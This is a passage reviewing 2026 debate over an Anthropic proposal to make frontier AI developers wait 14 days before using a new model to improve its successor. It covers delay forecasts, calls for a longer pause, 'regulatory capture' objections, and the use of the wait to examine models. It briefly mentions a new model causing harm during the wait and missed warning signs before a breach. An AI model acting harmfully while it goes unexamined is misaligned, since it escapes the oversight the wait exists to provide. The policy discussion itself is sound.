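In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain and generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement. They are also not independent of Gould and Bostock's estimates, because both sets use a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research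 as soon as possible and seek an international agreement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He calculates that even if research stopped completely during each wait, people would gain only 84 days over six generations of models. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same. Amodei argues that a complete stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI would bring great benefits. This argument against stopping doesn't explain why the wait should be 14 days rather than 30.

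Others object that the plan goes too far. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's wider proposals "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory assessments and audits, but it has less force against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models. VandeHei and Allen also note the opposite concern among safety advocates, that small models are risky too, especially those that people can download and modify.

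The estimates of delay also leave out the time a wait gives a developer to examine a new model before that model influences its successor. This time matters even if the wait delays superintelligence by only a few months. But Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research that improves future models, so a new model could still do harm in other work during the wait. The developer also has to use the time well. OpenAI staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face but did not understand them.
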